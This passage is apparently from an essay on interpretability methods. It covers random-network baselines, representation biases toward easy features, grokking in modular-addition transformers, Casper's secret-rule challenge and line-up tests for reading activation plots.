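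One of their checks is weaker than it looks. When they varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of the standard value, the number of face units hardly changed. But in a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights of a layer only doubles its activations, so it can't change which pictures activate a unit most.

### Readable features in random language models

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of mostly inactive latents, have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A separate language model then wrote a description of each sampled latent from text that activated it. To score the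 description, Heap and colleagues had that model use it to judge whether the words marked in other examples activated the latent.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where Heap and colleagues replaced each word's numbers with new random noise every time the word occurred.

A likely reason is that many latents in a random model respond to a single word or part of a word. Random weights don't erase the difference between "harbour" and "violin", and a latent that is active on the word "harbour" is easy to describe correctly. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to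 layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise from layer to layer.

### The dead salmon and the randomised network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the photographs' emotional content, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for a similar failure in the study of neural networks, where a complete analysis produces an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

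A correction for multiple tests was enough to deal with the salmon. It is not enough for a random network, whose activations really do differ between classes. The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to replace the usual comparison with chance by a comparison with randomised networks. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on *B* randomised ones, and summarises each result as a single number, such as a classifier's accuracy. Then

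*p* = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 out of 100 randomised networks do at least as well, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper tries this on linear classifiers that predict a property of a text from a layer's activations:

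| Property to predict | Trained model | Against a simple baseline | Against 100 randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | every layer does better | no layer is distinguishable, though the later ones tend upwards |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | large advantage | only the middle layers do better |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | large advantage, even before the first layer | the final layers do better |

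BERT's other layers may still contain information about parts of speech despite these results. Much of that information is already in the numbers that represent each word, and it survives a pass through random layers. The test measures what training has added to it.

How much training appears to have added depends on which parts of the network the researcher randomises. For the place names, the random networks kept Pythia's trained word embeddings, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Adding random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. This comparison therefore measures only what training added in the later layers. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested whether the model as a whole had learned anything about places.

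To check whether a pattern in a heatmap of hidden neurons comes from learning, one can draw the same plot for several untrained copies of the network. This takes little compute because the copies need no training. All the plots must use the same inputs, colour scale, and rules for normalising and sorting the rows. One can then count, say, the rows with a class selectivity above 0.9. If the trained network has 60 of them and the untrained copies have between 50 and 70, the count is no evidence of learning, however striking the rows look.

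### What the comparison can establish

In defense of these methods, trained and untrained networks do differ measurably. Differences appear in the entropy of latents and in the middle layers of BERT, and Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found them. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores separated a trained one-layer language model from a random one, and Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from untrained ones. Small Pythia models with random weights also scored relatively low.

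Comparing a trained network with untrained copies of it is a useful control. If a pattern appears only in the trained network, the inputs and architecture alone can't explain it, so training must have contributed. But the network may not use the pattern, because the neurons behind it could have no effect on the output.

It would also be a mistake to dismiss every pattern found in an untrained network, because the network may come to depend on something that was there before training. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), one of the features the network had to output was the value of a single input. A linear classifier could read this feature from the last hidden layer of an *untrained* network with at least 98% accuracy. After training, the network relied on the feature, and shifting the activations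 in the corresponding direction reversed the network's answer.

### A strong signal and a faint one

That experiment tested whether features that matter equally also show up equally in the activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers and two outputs on lists of zeros and ones. The first output had to copy one input. The second had to be 1 if an odd number of four other inputs were 1, which extends XOR to four inputs. The remaining inputs were noise. The network learned the easy first task almost at once and the hard second task much later, but it eventually made no mistakes on either, even for new inputs.

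They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer could be predicted from each feature's value alone. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in a follow-up essay, *Representation biases*, that the easy feature predicted over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. Most of the layer's 64 neurons responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one tended to vary more with the easy one.

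Two invented neurons show how a network can depend on so faint a signal. Let *E* be the easy feature and *H* the hard one, both either 0 or 1 and equally often each:

| | *E* = 0, *H* = 0 | *E* = 0, *H* = 1 | *E* = 1, *H* = 0 | *E* = 1, *H* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n*₁ = 3*E* + *H* | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| *n*₂ = 3*E* | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The next layer can recover both features exactly, since *E* = *n*₂/3 and *H* = *n*₁ − *n*₂. But *E* accounts for 95% of the variance and *H* for 5%, so both rows look like detectors of *E*. A reader might even take one row for a slightly noisy copy of the other, although the difference between them is the hard feature, *H*.

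In this example, adding 1 to *n*₁ is enough to switch *H* on, but switching *E* on without disturbing *H* requires adding 3 to both neurons. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in their network. They could reverse its answer for either feature without affecting its answer for the other, so both features played a causal role. The hard feature was fainter but needed a smaller change.

Methods that keep only the strongest patterns will lose the hard feature. When the layer was reduced to the two directions with the most variance, the network still got the easy feature right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to recover. The same bias toward strong patterns can distort comparisons between networks. By a common measure of similarity between layers, a network trained on both tasks looked very much like one trained only on the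 easy task, and very different from one trained only on the hard task.

### Why the easy feature takes up more room

Part of the reason is that the network learns the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature to completion before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Features present in 10% of the data also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of it, although the network's outputs for both were perfectly accurate. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, features that came earlier in the model's output tended to take up more variance in the final layer. A bright row may reflect the history of the training run as much as the task.

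The other part is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature, as the two XOR networks show. The sum network's only task is XOR, yet the XOR answer explains only 9% of the variance of its two hidden neurons, while each of the two inputs explains 45%. In the difference network, the answer and the two inputs each explain a third. Much of the activity a layer uses to compute a hard feature therefore doesn't look like that feature.

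To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues counted all the variance that depended on any of the 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs, not just on the final answer. With this measure, and with the hard feature trained first, the gap disappeared. But they could only do the calculation because they knew which inputs belonged to the hard feature, which someone studying an ordinary network usually doesn't know.

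A reader can't correct for the bias towards easier features by assuming that faint patterns are the important ones. The bias was common across the networks tested, but it sometimes reversed. In ResNet image networks, an object's shape accounted for more of the variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. With the popular training method Adam and a moderate amount of dropout, the simple network slightly favoured the hard feature.

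Experiments on the activations don't fully solve the problem either. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually choose what to intervene on by first looking for strong patterns. The easy feature did matter in this network, and an intervention can confirm that without revealing that there was another feature to test. They recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, because a reader who knows that the network also reports the hard feature will notice that the bright pattern can't explain how it does so.

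### Computing on encrypted numbers

The same essay uses homomorphic encryption to show how different a system's internal states can be from what it computes. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces a new encrypted result that only someone with the key can read.

A toy version shows how this is possible. Pick a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, add a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. To decrypt, divide by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0).

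- A 1 might become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714.
- Another 1 might become 1 + 4 + 1,212 = 1,217.
- A 0 might become 0 + 8 + 505 = 513.

Adding two encrypted numbers now computes XOR. The sum of 714 and 513 is 1,227, which leaves a remainder of 15 and so stands for 1. The sum of 714 and 1,217 is 1,931, which leaves 12 and stands for 0. Multiplying them computes AND. This works as long as the small remainders don't grow past 101.

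A heatmap of such numbers would be useless to anyone without the key. The two 1s have very different values, one even and one odd, and encrypting the same input again would give another value. Yet the system computes XOR as reliably as the sum network does and still holds all the information about its inputs.

The example proves that a system can compute with features that aren't legible in its internal states, but it isn't evidence that trained networks hide their features this way. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that such constraints may push learning systems towards simpler formats.

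## Have activation plots ever revealed a known mechanism?

In a few small trained networks, plots of the hidden neurons gave people clues to the actual computation. These networks are at the opposite extreme from encrypted numbers, where the system works but nobody can read its internal states. How much the plots contributed depends on what else these people knew and tested.

### A family tree and bands of dots

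Geoffrey Hinton described an early case in *Learning distributed representations of concepts* (1986). His network received a person and a relationship, such as "aunt", and had to name the relative. The facts came from two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. Every person had a separate input, and all 24 fed the same six hidden neurons.

Hinton drew the weight from each person to each of the six neurons. Only one person's input is on at a time, so a neuron's activation depends only on that person's weight and the bias, and the drawing can be read like a per-input plot with 24 columns. One neuron separated the English people from the Italians, another sorted people by generation, and a third separated the two branches of each family. The inputs didn't encode any of these properties, so the network must have learned them from the training facts.

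This suggests that the network can work out the answer's generation from the person's generation and the relationship, since an aunt, for example, belongs to the generation above. It would then not need to store every fact separately. Hinton had better evidence for this than the drawing. He trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, and it then got most of the other four right, though four facts are a small test. In the drawing, he arranged the columns to match the family trees, which he already knew. If the names had been in alphabetical order, the generation neuron's row would have looked like a random mixture of strong and weak cells.

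Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995) reported a second case in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*. They trained a network to sort short logical arguments by type and validity. Its hidden neurons had a bell-shaped activation function, which is high only for a narrow range of *z*. For each neuron, they plotted every training argument as a dot positioned by the neuron's activation, much like the jitterplots Gale and colleagues later made for AlexNet. The dots fell into separate bands. Berkeley and colleagues compared the arguments within each band and found that nearly all the bands had a recognisable meaning, such as a particular logical connective.

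Bands in a dot plot can show information that class averages lose. In the plot of *h*₁ from the sum network, for example, the inputs of class 1 form their own band. But bands alone are not evidence of learning, since the random neuron with weights 0.7 and −0.4 also has three bands, at 0, 0.3 and 0.7. With more inputs, random weights stop producing visible bands, because 20 unequal weights allow about a million different sums and the dots run together. Clear bands in a larger network therefore suggest that a neuron depends on only a few properties of its input. To find out which properties, Berkeley and colleagues had to examine the arguments themselves.

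### Waves in a network that adds

The best-known success comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. Both numbers run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It had one attention layer followed by 512 hidden ReLU neurons. It soon memorised the training pairs, but it could add pairs it had never seen only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call such delayed learning **grokking**.

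Nanda and colleagues drew a square with the first number, *a*, along one side and the second, *b*, along the other, and coloured each cell by one neuron's activation for that pair. This is one row of a per-input plot rearranged into a square, and it covers every input the network can receive. The square showed regular waves with a frequency of 42, meaning that the neuron's activation goes through 42 cycles as one of the numbers runs through all 113 values. Other neurons showed similar waves.

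Waves are what one would expect if the network treats numbers as positions on a circle. A clock face adds in this way. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and three hours are 90 degrees, which makes 390 degrees, or 30 degrees after a full turn, and that is one o'clock. Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network does the same with trigonometry:

1. It turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. Here *w* is 2π*k*/113, and *k* is the frequency.
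2. It multiplies and combines these numbers to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. For the cosine, the rule is cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, it calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 if *c* is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It adds up the results for several frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

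The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong ones. At any one frequency, some wrong answer is only 3.2 degrees from the right one on the circle and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. But different wrong answers come close at different frequencies. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they are weighted equally, their scores add up to 5 for the right answer and about −2 for the answer that is too large by one.

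Nanda and colleagues called the waves "suggestive evidence" and tested the idea in three ways. They first looked at the weights from the hidden neurons to the output. Through these weights, the output depends almost entirely on the layer's activations along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The cosine or sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) accounted for 93 to 98% of the variance in the activations along those directions.

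The researchers then found that, for 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activations. When they replaced the activations of these 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, the network's accuracy did not change.

The third group of tests removed parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, while removing all the other frequencies reduced it by 70%. When the researchers deleted the ten directions from the hidden activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

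Nanda and colleagues got the idea from the plot, but most of this evidence isn't in it. The pattern was also visible only because numbers have a natural order in which to arrange the columns. In random order, the same activations would have looked like noise.

Reordering the inputs for each neuron to match its frequency can make the pattern even clearer. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) do this in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. For a frequency of 42, the columns would go 0, 35, 70, 105, 27 and so on, in steps of 35 that wrap around at 113. Since 42 × 35 is 1,470, one more than a multiple of 113, each step moves the angle by 3.2 degrees, and 42 narrow waves become a single broad one.

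### The clock and the pizza

The waves fit more than one algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add numbers modulo 59. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other had a constant attention pattern, so its attention layer could only add its inputs together. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, but Zhong and colleagues argued that the two networks used the circles differently.

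They called the algorithm from the earlier study the **clock**. In their alternative, the **pizza**, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, 2 and 4 lie at 60 and 120 degrees, so their midpoint is at 90 degrees. The midpoint of 1 and 5 is also at 90 degrees, but closer to the centre. For 9 + 9, both numbers and their midpoint are at 270 degrees. All three sums equal 6 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is closest to, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

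The two algorithms give these scores to the correct answer:

| Pair | Sum modulo 12 | Clock | Pizza (the midpoint's distance from the centre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza fails if the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because all such midpoints are at the centre. Its formula for the score of an answer *c* is the clock's formula with one extra factor:

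- clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The clock algorithm has to multiply numbers that depend on *a* by numbers that depend on *b*, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can produce easily. The difference network, for instance, computes |*x*₁ − *x*₂| with two ReLU neurons.

Zhong and colleagues used several tests to tell the algorithms apart. The simplest checked whether the score of the right answer depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, as the pizza algorithm's formula predicts. It did in the network with constant attention, which measured 0.17 on a scale from 0 (the score depends only on the difference) to 1 (the difference has no influence). It hardly did in the ordinary network, which measured 0.85.

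Another test compared how the output responds to a slight change in the network's description of *a* with how it responds to one in the description of *b*. In a sum such as 2 + 5, increasing either number by 0.1 has the same effect, but in a product such as 2 × 5, increasing the 2 by 0.1 adds 0.5 and increasing the 5 by 0.1 adds only 0.2. The two responses had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in the network with constant attention, but only 0.33 in the ordinary one.

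Zhong and colleagues also reduced the network with constant attention to one circle at a time and compared its scores with the two formulas. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, and the clock formula explained 75%. A researcher who knew only about the clock might have taken 75% as reasonable support for it.

Most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained did not use circles, so the circle-based explanation does not cover them. Among one-layer transformers that could add perfectly, 34% arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left those algorithms for later study.

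### One algorithm after all?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it with the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each frequency in the network narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as this account predicts.

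They also found that a first-layer neuron adds one wave in *a* to one wave in *b* before the ReLU, whereas Nanda and colleagues had used formulas that include products of the two waves. These descriptions are largely compatible, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the activations *after* the ReLU, and applying a nonlinear function to a sum can create products. Squaring *u* + *v*, for example, gives a term 2*uv*. So two people could describe the same neuron differently if one plotted *z* and the other plotted the activation.

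*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim and argues that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. If the waves in *a* and *b* peak at the same place, the numbers before the ReLU are all weighted sums of the midpoint's two coordinates, so the layer starts from the pizza's description of the input. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published clock network and grouped its neurons by frequency. In the group they show, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variance, and the points plotted along them formed the filled disc expected of a pizza. They also added up the activation plots of all the neurons in a group, and both the clock and the pizza network were most active where *a* and *b* were close together.

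They then compared hundreds of networks, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention. The places where single neurons were most active had nearly the same distribution in both types. The distance between the two distributions was about 0.02 to 0.03, on a measure where 0 means they are identical. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' two tests could always tell the types apart.

However, when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied the same distance measure to the responses to small changes in *a* and *b*, the two types scored 0.77, which they classify as a very strong difference. They also report that some neurons in the ordinary transformers contain an additional term that depends directly on *a* + *b*, and they suggest that the attention layer acts as a weak source of multiplication. There is strong evidence that the hidden neurons look alike in both types. Whether the networks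 use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description of an algorithm should be, and the networks with ordinary attention seem to do at least a little of what the clock requires.

Even networks that share an algorithm can differ in how many neurons carry it. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer to add modulo 31. They estimated how many neurons the network effectively uses from the size *s* of each neuron's outgoing weights:

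effective number = (Σ *s*)² / Σ *s*²

The effective number of neurons is 2 for four neurons with sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0, and 4 for four neurons of equal size. With a standard training method, the effective number was about 154, and about 84 neurons had almost no outgoing weight. When the researchers changed the method so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, the effective number rose to about 254. Both networks used the same kind of trigonometric calculation, and a trigonometric function fitted to either network's scores classified every test pair correctly. Someone counting wavy rows would therefore learn little about the algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the random starting weights determine the frequencies a network adopts, so which waves appear depends partly on chance.

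### A secret rule for handwritten digits

The researchers who studied modular addition knew what task their network was trained on, but in 2023 Stephen Casper set a challenge in which participants didn't. He had trained a small image network to sort MNIST digits into two classes by a secret rule. Participants received the network and the images, but no labels. They knew that the rule was simple, that the network followed it on 95.58% of the test images, and that a particular picture of a handwritten 1 was a clue.

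The winning solvers began with a layer of 200 hidden neurons. They projected each image's 200 activations onto the two directions with the most variance and drew a scatterplot, colouring each dot by the network's answer. The dots formed a V, with class 0 images near the corner and class 1 images along the two arms. This suggested that class 1 contained two different kinds of image.

Next, the solvers generated an image for each neuron to activate it as strongly as possible. Many of these images looked like a 1, and many others looked like the negative of a 1, dark where a 1 would be bright. The neurons with images like a 1 accounted for one arm of the V, and those with negative images accounted for the other. When they fed the clue image to the network, it landed at the far end of the first arm, and its negative landed in the direction of the second.

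They still had to find the exact rule, which took some trial and error. Let *t* be the clue image, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The score of an image *x* is

score = Σ *x*ₖ(*t*ₖ − 0.5), summed over all pixels *k*

Ink where the 1 is bright raises the score, and ink anywhere else lowers it. Suppose an image has only four pixels and *t* is (1, 1, 0, 0). The image (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 1, its negative (0, 0, 1, 1) scores −1, and (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 0. Images with very high or very low scores belong to class 1, and the rest belong to class 0. This rule matched the network's classifications on 96.2% of images.

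About 17,000 images were in class 1 because they resembled the 1, and about 14,000 because they resembled its negative. A class-average plot would have hidden this difference, because both types of neuron would seem to prefer class 1, like *g*₁ and *g*₂ in the difference network.

The solvers then tested their explanation by silencing neurons. They first set activations to zero, which gave misleading results. The neurons that detected the negative had a baseline below zero, so this pushed nearly every image into class 1. When the solvers used each neuron's lowest activation instead, the results fitted the explanation. Silencing the 31 detectors of the negative reduced performance to chance on images that resembled the negative but hardly affected performance on images that resembled a 1. Silencing the 48 detectors of the 1 had the opposite effect.

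The strictest test covered the whole layer at once. The solvers replaced each detector's activation with its activation for another image that, according to their explanation, should affect the neuron in the same way. For the other 121 neurons, which they considered useless, they used activations from random images. The network still gave the same answer for 93 to 94% of images, so the explanation accounts for most of its behaviour. Casper confirmed that they had found the right rule.

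### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses pictures of hidden neurons to judge how well a network is organised inside, whereas the researchers in the earlier cases used them to find out how a network works. Each network in the paper draws a single image. Its inputs are a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and its outputs are the pixel's colour. When every position is fed in turn, the outputs form a complete picture, and so do the activations of each hidden neuron. A reader can therefore see what every neuron does for every pixel.

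One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the program produced slightly altered versions, generation after generation, with no fixed goal. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into ordinary layers. They then took a second network with the same design, started it from random weights, and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull. The two networks' output images look identical.

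The two networks' hidden neurons look different. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and particular neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and symmetry seems to appear only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of internal organisation **fractured** when the network computes a single idea several times in separate pieces, and **entangled** when things that should be independent affect one another.

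A small example shows what is at stake. Both of these functions are symmetric:

- *f*(*x*) = 1 · |*x*|
- *g*(*x*) = 1 · ReLU(*x*) + 1 · ReLU(−*x*)

*f* and *g* give the same output for every *x*. But if one of the weights changes from 1 to 1.1, *f* stays symmetric, while *g* gives 1.1 on one side and 1 on the other, because its symmetry depends on two separate weights that happen to match.

Kumar and colleagues tested the skull networks this way, changing one weight at a time and watching the output. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or make one eye wink, and the image remained a skull. In the trained network, nearly every change distorted the image in a meaningless way. This is better evidence than how the hidden neurons look, because a recognisable picture can have nothing to do with the task, as Braun and colleagues showed with their elephants.

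One objection is that the trained network might be equally well organised in directions other than its neurons, as a rotated linear layer would be. Kumar and colleagues reply that the hidden images contain fine-grained patterns that hardly resemble a skull in any combination. They also plotted the directions with the most variance and changed the weights in random directions, and still saw disorder in the trained network but not in the evolved one. This answer is reasonable, but it rests largely on judgement by eye. The researchers also selected the weight changes shown in the paper, though they say they tried to show both networks at their best, and they published all the others.

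A more serious problem is that the two networks differ in too many ways for us to identify the cause. One grew over many generations as people chose offspring that still looked interesting after random changes, which favours networks that survive such changes, whereas the other only had to match a finished image. Kumar and colleagues accept part of this and say their results don't show that all networks trained with the usual method must be fractured.

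Kumar and colleagues' larger worry is that fracture makes language models worse at generalising and at learning new things. The skull can't be used to test this, because the network has already seen every pixel. They offer examples of model behaviour instead. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. This fits the idea that the model has separate mechanisms for the same arithmetic, but confirming it would require looking inside the model. They also concede that such failures are harder to find in newer models.

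### More than one explanation can fit

A successful test of one explanation does not rule out others, and the alternatives are easiest to count in tiny networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) counted them in networks trained on simple Boolean functions such as XOR. They searched in two ways. In one, they looked for every part of the network that could reproduce its behaviour alone, then for every way to interpret that part. In the other, they started from possible algorithms and looked for places in the network where the activations behaved as the algorithm required when the researchers changed them.

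Both searches found many answers. Different parts of one network could reproduce its behaviour, and the same part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the intervention tests, and a single algorithm could match different places in the network. By the criteria in common use, explaining these networks was therefore a non-identifiable problem, meaning one with more than one valid answer.

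One explanation of the sum network, for example, is that *h*₁ represents "at least one input is on", *h*₂ represents "both are on", and the output is 1 if only the first is true. Another is that *h*₁ represents the *number* of inputs that are on, and the network subtracts 2 if both are. We can test these explanations by replacing either neuron's activation with its activation for another input. Since *h*₁ can be 0, 1 or 2 and *h*₂ can be 0 or 1, there are six combinations. Both explanations predict the right class for all six, so we can only distinguish them by the exact output. When *h*₁ is 2 and *h*₂ is 0, the network outputs 2, as the counting explanation predicts, whereas the first explanation predicts 1.

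A finer measurement can thus settle some of these cases, but not those where the explanations agree on everything one can measure. Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation must be unique, or whether it is enough that it lets people predict and control the network. The second standard seems sufficient for many practical purposes, but someone who claims to have found *the* mechanism is also claiming that the explanation is unique.

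Researchers have run into this problem with trained networks too. After the success with modular addition, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a generalised version of the clock also explained networks that combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues examined networks trained under the same conditions and found an algorithm based on subsets of permutations instead.

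### What the successful cases had in common

The cases differ in size and subject, but they resemble one another in how much of the network's behaviour the pictures covered and in how far the researchers went beyond them:

| Case | Inputs in the pictures | Evidence beyond the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Family trees | all 24 people | four facts held back from training |
| Logical arguments | the whole training set | comparison of the arguments in each band |
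| Modular addition | all 12,769 pairs | weights, formulas for neurons, removal of frequencies |
| Casper's digits | tens of thousands of images | silenced and replaced activations, Casper's confirmation |
| Skull | every pixel of the image | changes to single weights |

In three of these cases, the plots covered every input the network could receive or would ever need to handle. This is possible only for very small tasks. Adding three numbers modulo 113 instead of two would raise the number of inputs from 12,769 to about 1.4 million, and no set of photographs can include every image a network might receive.

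Having few kinds of neurons made a plot easier to interpret than simply having few neurons. Nearly all of the 512 neurons in the addition network belonged to one of five frequencies, so readers didn't have to make sense of 512 unrelated rows. The useful neurons in Casper's network were of only two types. Newgas's network for computing AND was also small, but its neurons couldn't be grouped this way because every neuron contributed to every answer.

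The strongest explanations also predicted what would happen if someone changed the network. This makes the explanations of modular addition and of Casper's digits more convincing than the reading of the family trees. It also meant that Zhong and colleagues could question the modular addition explanation with new tests rather than just reinterpret the same waves.

Finally, the researchers knew enough to recognise the mechanism when they saw it. Hinton knew the family trees, the link between waves and circles is well known in mathematics, and Casper had provided a picture of a 1. A mechanism is much harder to recognise in a network whose task has no known solution, such as telling apart thousands of kinds of object. Nanda and colleagues write that even the analysis of modular addition took a great deal of manual effort, and that larger models would need automated methods.

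## What checks turn the reading of a plot into evidence?

The people who worked out Casper's secret rule and the waves in modular addition used their plots to make predictions, then tried to disprove them. Anyone with access to a network can do the same, and can start by testing the person who reads the plot.

### Testing the reader

If a plot explains a neuron to someone, that person should be able to predict how the neuron will respond to new inputs. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, apply a similar standard to saliency maps and cite two experiments. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2017) asked people to predict how a network would answer questions about pictures. Showing people maps of the parts of the picture or question that most influenced the network's answer did not improve their predictions. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that saliency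 maps only slightly improved people's predictions of a network's output for new images.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that saliency maps may look meaningful to people while having little to do with the network. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of a network's weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same map. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, often produced similar pictures. People pay attention to edges, so the maps matched what they expected to see.

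Those results concern saliency maps and don't show how well people read heatmaps of hidden neurons, but the same kind of experiment would work for both. One could show a reader a neuron's activations for 50 inputs, then two new inputs, and ask which of the two activates the neuron more. A reader who only guessed would get at least 15 out of 20 such questions right about 2% of the time. A second group should answer without seeing the activations, because some pairs are easy to guess. For example, a thickly drawn letter may activate most neurons more than a thin one.

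### Hiding the plot in a line-up

Readers can also see patterns in noise. Buja and colleagues described a test for this in 2009, the **line-up**, which works like the police procedure of the same name. For a class-average plot, it goes as follows:

1. Keep the activations as they are, but shuffle the class labels among the inputs.
2. Calculate the class averages again, and scale and sort the rows by the same rules as in the real plot.
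3. Repeat this until there are 19 such decoys.
4. Put the real plot at a random place among them, and ask someone who has never seen it to pick the odd one out.

If the activations are unrelated to the classes, the real plot is no different from the 19 shuffled decoys, and the reader has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. With 99 decoys, the chance is 1 in 100.

The decoys need the same scaling and sorting as the real plot because these steps can create patterns from noise. With 100 images per class, the shuffled class means vary by about a tenth of a neuron's standard deviation, and scaling and sorting turn that variation into the same staircase of dark blocks that random weights produce. By comparing the real plot with the 19 decoys, a reader can judge how much of its staircase to ignore.

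Five readers who all pick the real plot do not provide five independent pieces of evidence, because they are judging the same 20 plots. If the real plot happens to be the most striking by luck, every careful reader will pick it.

A correct pick also shows only that the activations differ between classes, which they could do even in an untrained network with random weights. To check whether training has added anything visible, one can use plots from 19 untrained copies of the network as the decoys.

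A wrong pick, on the other hand, does not show that the information is missing. In the sum network, the mean of *h*₁ is 1 in both classes. If we relabel the inputs so that (0, 0) and (0, 1) form one class, the means become 0.5 and 1.5. The decoy now looks more informative than the real plot, although *h*₁ identifies the real class of every input. (A real line-up needs more data, because there are only three ways to split four inputs into two pairs.)

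### Writing the reading down

The line-up tests whether a plot contains a pattern, but not whether the reader interprets it correctly. Leavitt and Morcos argue that intuition is good for forming hypotheses about networks but poor for testing them. They ask researchers to make claims that a result could prove wrong. Otherwise, they warn, people can treat a picture like a Rorschach test and see what they already believe.

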